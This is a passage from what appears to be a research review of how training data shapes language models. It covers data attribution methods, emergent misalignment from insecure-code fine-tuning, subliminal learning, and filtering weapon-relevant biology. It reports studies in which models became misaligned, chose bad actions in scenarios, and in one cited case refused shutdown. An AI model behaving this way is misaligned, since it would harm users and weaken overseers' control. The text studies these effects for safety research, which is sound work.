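Each of the 12 open models was trained on 5,400 code examples with two seeds. Only two were significantly more misaligned with both seeds than their counterparts trained on secure code. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gap on a ten-point scale was 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other. Three more models showed a significant gap with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gaps were 0.99 and 2.06, and only the second was significant. Two seeds are too few to tell how much variation is typical, but the same dataset clearly doesn't have one fixed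 effect.

The length of training also mattered. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any misalignment was detectable, so stopping then would have avoided most of the harm. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise found that misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference. Developers can use this pattern only once training is under way.

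Small features of the data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this apparent effect came from differences in response length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the internal changes also differ between datasets. Suppressing the pattern of activity associated with a model's own misalignment made it behave better, but suppressing the pattern from a version trained on insecure code made it behave worse.

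This variation may arise partly because examples of insecure code do not settle how a model should answer questions about friendship. Feng and colleagues found that behaviours varied much more between runs when the training data specified them only loosely than when it gave a clear rule.

### From whole datasets to one example

Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment are both effects of whole datasets, and neither shows that a single list of numbers or piece of insecure code can noticeably change a model. The student models in Nief and colleagues' experiment trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. Even if the share of answers mentioning wolves had risen from 0% to 100%, with every list contributing equally and the effects adding up, each list would have contributed only 0.01 percentage points.

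Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, help explain why one list has so little effect. They gave a teacher a preference by adding a known steering vector, then measured how closely a student's learned vector pointed in the same direction. Tens of thousands of lists were not enough to recover the vector fully when the student trained on the numbers the teacher had picked, but a few hundred were enough to recover it almost exactly when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.

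A few hundred lists therefore contain enough variety to reveal the preference. Each number is noisy, though, because it is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. If a vector raises the teacher's probability of picking 7 from 10% to 11%, a single 7 is almost no evidence about the vector, but thousands of draws would reveal the difference.

In Chen and colleagues' approximation, the gradient at each step is

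curvature × (teacher's vector − student's vector) + noise

The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. The student picks up the teacher's vector quickly where the curvature is high, but needs many more steps where it is low, and those steps also amplify the noise. Training on new lists can average this noise away, but training longer on the same lists can't.

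As a rough estimate, if the preference in 10,000 lists is three times as strong as the noise, then in a single list it is only 3% as strong as the noise. Almost half of the lists would push the student away from the teacher's preference, so even someone who knew that the teacher loved wolves couldn't confidently predict what one of its lists would do.

This also means that checking examples one at a time can't show that a dataset is safe. Each list of numbers looks harmless and is nearly harmless on its own, but training on 10,000 of them can give a model a strong preference.

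### Small models as a guide to larger ones

Predictions work much better for large changes to the data. Developers often train small proxy models on different datasets to see which will be best for a large model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether this works. They trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia and selections meant to improve particular skills, and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text.

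The datasets that gave a low loss in small models generally did so in large ones too. This was true even for small models with 57 million weights, which used 175 times less compute than the largest models, which had 760 million weights. On some tests, the small models answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated strongly with those of the large models. The smallest models, with 40 million weights, were less reliable as proxies. They still worked well as proxies on four of the six tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions.

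These correlations are for average losses after the whole dataset was changed. For individual test questions, the proxies predicted the large models' losses well on most items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but less well on SQuAD.

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small models can help identify which training examples matter to a large one. They calculated TRAK scores for image classifiers of different sizes and used them to predict how the largest classifier would respond to training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, TRAK scores from the largest classifier had a linear datamodeling score of 0.21, and those from classifiers 1,000 times smaller had a score of 0.19. The small classifiers' scores were thus almost as predictive as the large one's, but neither set was very predictive. Some of the shortfall comes from random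 differences between the retrained models, so the TRAK scores may predict the effect of the data better than these figures indicate.

A proxy can also miss an effect that appears only in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in open models with more than 200 billion weights. A developer who first tried the insecure code on a model with 8 billion weights would probably have seen nothing unusual. A proxy can miss subliminal learning too, because it depends so much on the particular model. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights as teacher and student, only 18% of the students exceeded every control. Among those, the median rise was 1.9 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when the teacher and student were the same model.

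## Questions that span many uses of a model

A developer deciding whether to keep a document in the training data usually cares about more than the loss on one prompt, because people will use the model for many purposes. The document may help with some, harm others and make no difference to the rest. Asking how the document affected the model therefore means asking about each use separately.

### A table of data changes and uses

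We can arrange the answers in a table, with a row for each change to the data and a column for each use. In the invented example below, each change removes document A, B or C. Each entry is a leave-one-out effect on loss, so a negative number means the document helps.

| Document | Recipes | Contracts | Poems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
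| C | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Training one model without document A fills in A's whole row, because we can test that model on as many uses as we like. But the entries are noisy unless we repeat the training with many seeds. One backward pass through training, as in MAGIC, fills in a column instead. It estimates the effect of every document on one measurement, but only for one training run.

With billions of documents and a thousand uses, working by columns takes far less compute than working by rows. Even so, each pass covers one prompt and takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 1,000 prompts take the compute of 3,000 to 5,000 runs. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many test items.

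Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single CIFAR-10 test photograph, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the running time of TRAK and EK-FAC hardly rises with the number of photographs, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 photographs. Since they are also much less accurate, a developer with many uses to cover has to choose between good estimates for a few of them and poor estimates for many.

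### What an average hides

One pass is enough if we only want the average effect over all 1,000 prompts. Chen and colleagues point out that a single pass can compute the effect on any weighted sum of measurements, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. This takes as much compute as three to five training runs, instead of 3,000 to 5,000.

However, document A has an average effect of zero, the same as a document that changes nothing. Documents B and C have equal averages, although B helps a little with everything and C helps only with poems.

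We can detect this kind of cancellation with more passes. For each pass, we flip a coin for each use, multiply that use's loss by 1 or −1 depending on the result, and add up the losses. Document A's effects on recipes and contracts cancel if their two coins match, and add up to 0.2 or −0.2 if they don't. The square of the total is therefore 0 half the time and 0.04 half the time, with an average of 0.02, which equals 0.1² + 0.1². In general, the average square over many sets of coin flips is the sum of the squared effects, in which opposite effects can't cancel. Fifty passes would estimate this sum for every document with a standard error of at most 20%. We could then tell that document A affects at least one use, but not which one or in which direction.

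Chen and colleagues estimate the whole table from a limited number of passes. Each pass measures a different combination of prompts, and an extra calculation shows how closely each prompt's column matches the combinations measured so far. The method works well if many prompts depend on the training data in similar ways. The best combinations depend on the goal. Minimising the total squared error requires giving a prompt whose effects are ten times larger a hundred times the weight, while predicting the results of retraining equally well for every prompt requires weighting them all equally. Chen and colleagues tested a version for each goal on an image classifier and a small language model, and each did better at its own goal than the existing alternatives. But a prompt that depends on unusual data may match none of the measured combinations, and its estimates will then be poor.

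One can also average only over related uses. *ATHENA* (2026), a method for choosing training demonstrations for robots, ranks each demonstration by its influence on its own task and separately on the other tasks. It turns both ranks into scores and multiplies them. A demonstration with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09, while one with 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.25, so the method favours demonstrations that help with both their own task and the others. It still combines all the other tasks into one score, so opposite effects on them can cancel.

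### False alarms across many uses

Testing each use separately can also produce false alarms. If a document has no effect and we test 1,000 uses at the 5% level, we should expect about 50 false alarms. Because all the tests use the same trained models, the actual number could be anywhere from almost none to hundreds, depending on the group of runs.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%. A difference then has to exceed 4.06 standard errors instead of 1.96, and 80% power requires a true effect of 4.90 standard errors instead of 2.80. The rule for the number of runs becomes

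runs per group ≈ 48 × (sd / effect)²

which is about three times as many as for one use. Detecting an effect one tenth of the standard deviation takes about 4,800 runs with the document and 4,800 without, instead of 1,570 of each.

We could also use one set of runs to find candidates and a second set, with new seeds, to check them. If the document has no effect, about 50 uses will pass the first test and two or three of those will pass the second. This doubles the number of runs, but the remaining list is short enough to investigate further.

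### Choosing a measurement for an open-ended use

So far we have assumed that each use has an obvious measurement. But a developer may want to know which data make a chatbot malicious. No single prompt covers this question, so the developer has to choose something to measure, such as the loss on a reference text, the rate of a behaviour, or the strength of a concept inside the model.

Loss on a reference text works well with gradient-based methods, but the result can depend on how the text is written. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false and multiple choice with four lettered options, and compared the gradients of the answers in several language models. After a correction for noise, gradient similarity was about 0.4 (1 means the same direction)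 for questions from different benchmarks in the same format, but near zero for questions from the same benchmark in different types of format.

Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS had selected to improve performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool it came from. So a developer who measures medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions may mostly find examples that teach a model to answer multiple-choice questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that data in the same format often raises test scores, so selecting it isn't necessarily an error. But the same examples may do little to improve the model's answers to a patient who asks about a symptom in ordinary language.

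The rate of a behaviour is often closer to what the developer wants to know, and retraining experiments can measure it directly. A backward pass can't be used on the rate because it needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Each response either counts as the behaviour or doesn't, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. The developer can use a smooth measurement instead, such as the probability of one chosen response, but the result then depends again on the exact wording of that response.

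Rates and test scores can mislead too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a four-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure an internal concept instead. They take a vector that represents an "evil" persona in the model's internal activity and measure how strongly the activity points along it when the model processes a test example. They then replace the gradient of the loss in the influence function formula with the gradient of this measurement and leave the rest of the formula unchanged.

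One study compared two measurements of influence on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics. On three of the datasets, the two sets of influence scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, so the choice of measurement greatly affected which examples ranked highest.

One test response encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. When the measurement was the loss on this response, the most influential groups of training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and food. When the measurement was the evil vector, the most influential groups were about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, and came almost entirely from the malicious half of the data.

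Kowal and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained. Another language model judged how evil the responses were, and removing the examples chosen with the vector lowered the evil score more on all four datasets. This is good evidence that the vector was the better measurement for this purpose, but not that the individual scores were accurate, because the researchers removed examples in groups. A vector for a less distinct trait might also represent something other than what the developer intends.

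A simpler method compares the vector directly with the original model's activity on each training example. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full calculation took 1,170 seconds, and it can run before any fine-tuning. It worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples among the incorrect mathematics examples.

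### Uses that nobody can list

Even if we measure every known use well, we still leave out the unknown ones. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) notes that a deployed model may process millions or billions of queries, and proposes a way to attribute each one without calculating a new gradient for it. Such a method could greatly reduce the computation each column requires, but we can only fill in a column for a query that we have or can anticipate.

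Testing a random sample of past queries can't rule out rare effects. If a document affects none of 1,000 sampled queries, we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 0.3% of queries of that kind, but that could still be close to three million out of a billion. This estimate also assumes that the test would detect every effect in the sample and that people will keep using the model as they did before. Rare effects are a concern because, as Zhang and colleagues found, a training document's influence on other text tends to be concentrated on a few closely related passages.

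### Removing a whole category and retraining

Researchers who want to know how data affect a model across many uses often remove a whole category of text, retrain the model, and run a range of tests. O'Brien and colleagues did this to find out whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

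The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the version of the biology test that hides the answer choices. They were not clearly worse on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same, so the experiment compares training on the removed documents with training on some of the others a second time.

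The filtered models could still answer the biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on documents with false information about the subject. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. They also warn that removing so much text may have changed the models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

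Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a side effect of this kind when they removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. One filter removed whole documents, and another removed only the medical tokens within them. For the largest models, document filtering raised the loss on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. Token filtering raised it to that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less. Token filtering also slightly lowered scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

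Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model trained on data with only medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without a notable rise in other refusals. Tests of medical and general knowledge would not have revealed this difference.

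Averages can mislead in these experiments too. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They then compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory results. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the rank correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. It fell by 0.342 for retroviruses but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so the average understates the filter's effect on the first group and overstates it for the second.

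Filtering can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. Grosse and colleagues' influence scores had linked a model's refusal to be shut down to a science-fiction scene about a computer called Hal. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the effect of such text by retraining. They filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines, which together made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. In other versions, they kept all the original text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well.

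They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
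| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples reduced bad choices much more than removing the existing discussion did, but it also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by up to four percentage points. The reported error margins reflect eight ways of presenting each question, not different training seeds, so we don't know how much the rates would vary between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be noise, but the rise from 45% to 51% might be noise.

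### When later training changes the answer

These effects may not last if someone trains the model further. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of even their largest protein model for less than $80 of computing time. But O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still hadn't fully caught up with the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

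*DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress medical knowledge, found that a filtered model matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after training on only about 100,000 tokens of them. The model may not have regained the medical knowledge, because loss can fall quickly as a model learns the style of the text. How durable a filter appears therefore depends partly on how durability is measured.

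Later training can reverse an effect. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training to make them helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model whose earlier training included text about badly behaved AI chose bad actions less often than the unfiltered model. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI remained the best of the four.

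Some effects of training data appear only after further training, so an earlier test can miss them. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on web text and another on code. Neither dataset contained any arithmetic, and neither model could solve any of the 200 arithmetic test problems. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the model pretrained on code solved 130 and the one pretrained on web text solved 26.

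### Why category experiments don't measure single documents

Dividing a category's effect by the number of documents in it doesn't give the effect of each document, because some documents repeat each other and others may have had no effect or the opposite effect. A category can also leave out important documents. Rathi and Radford note that their filter looks for medical content, although text without medical content can also help a model learn medicine.

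Removing a category works as an experiment because the effect can be large enough to stand out from the noise after one or a few runs. The same experiment on a single document would be far more expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and detecting an effect one tenth of the standard deviation takes about 3,140 runs in total, or 63 million hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, measuring the effect of one document on one use would cost about $250 million.

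O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small part of the data. They expect it to work less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which many kinds of text can teach. If they are right, a category experiment may show where a model learned a fact but not where it learned a general tendency. However, Tice and colleagues found that filtering did reduce bad choices before the later training, which complicates this view.

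### Should attribution be judged by the decisions it improves?

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that we should judge attribution by how useful it is for deciding what to train on. In their view, a ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it. But if researchers can work out what the highest-ranked documents have in common, developers can look for that property in new data without recalculating influence scores.

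Matlin and colleagues propose a test of this idea. One group uses attribution to find a useful property and then selects data with that property from a new collection. Another group selects data with a method that needs less compute, such as a classifier that recognises good text. Both get the same total compute, including whatever the first group uses for attribution, so the second can use the difference for more training or for trying other mixtures. If the properties found through attribution don't lead to better models, Matlin and colleagues accept that their position fails. They also want every test to cover related abilities, safety and general language skill, and they wouldn't let a gain in one make up for an unacceptable loss in another.

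Their main example is a study by Coalson and colleagues, who used influence scores to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had picked out toxic passages, but also common words and odd tokens in harmless documents. Coalson and colleagues then adjusted the scores and discouraged the model from learning about 2% of the tokens, which cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that this works on a new collection of text, or that it beats a classifier that needs little compute, once the compute for the influence scores is counted.

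Some evidence supports looking at properties instead of individual documents. In the arithmetic experiments by Lee and colleagues, patterns across formats carried over between runs, although scores for single blocks didn't. But the same formats supplied many of both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so a developer who knows that a format matters still doesn't know whether to add more of it. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on practical tasks, found that no method was best at all of them, so a method that helps select pretraining data may be a poor choice for tracing a fact.

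The proposed test would help developers, who mostly make decisions about large amounts of data. But it wouldn't show whether an explanation is correct, because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, a change to the data can improve a model even if the explanation that led to it was wrong. An accurate estimate of one document's effect, meanwhile, might never change a pretraining decision, because removing one document from billions saves almost nothing. A journalist who wants to know whether one article affected a model would still need that estimate, and so would an engineer tracing a dangerous answer to its source.
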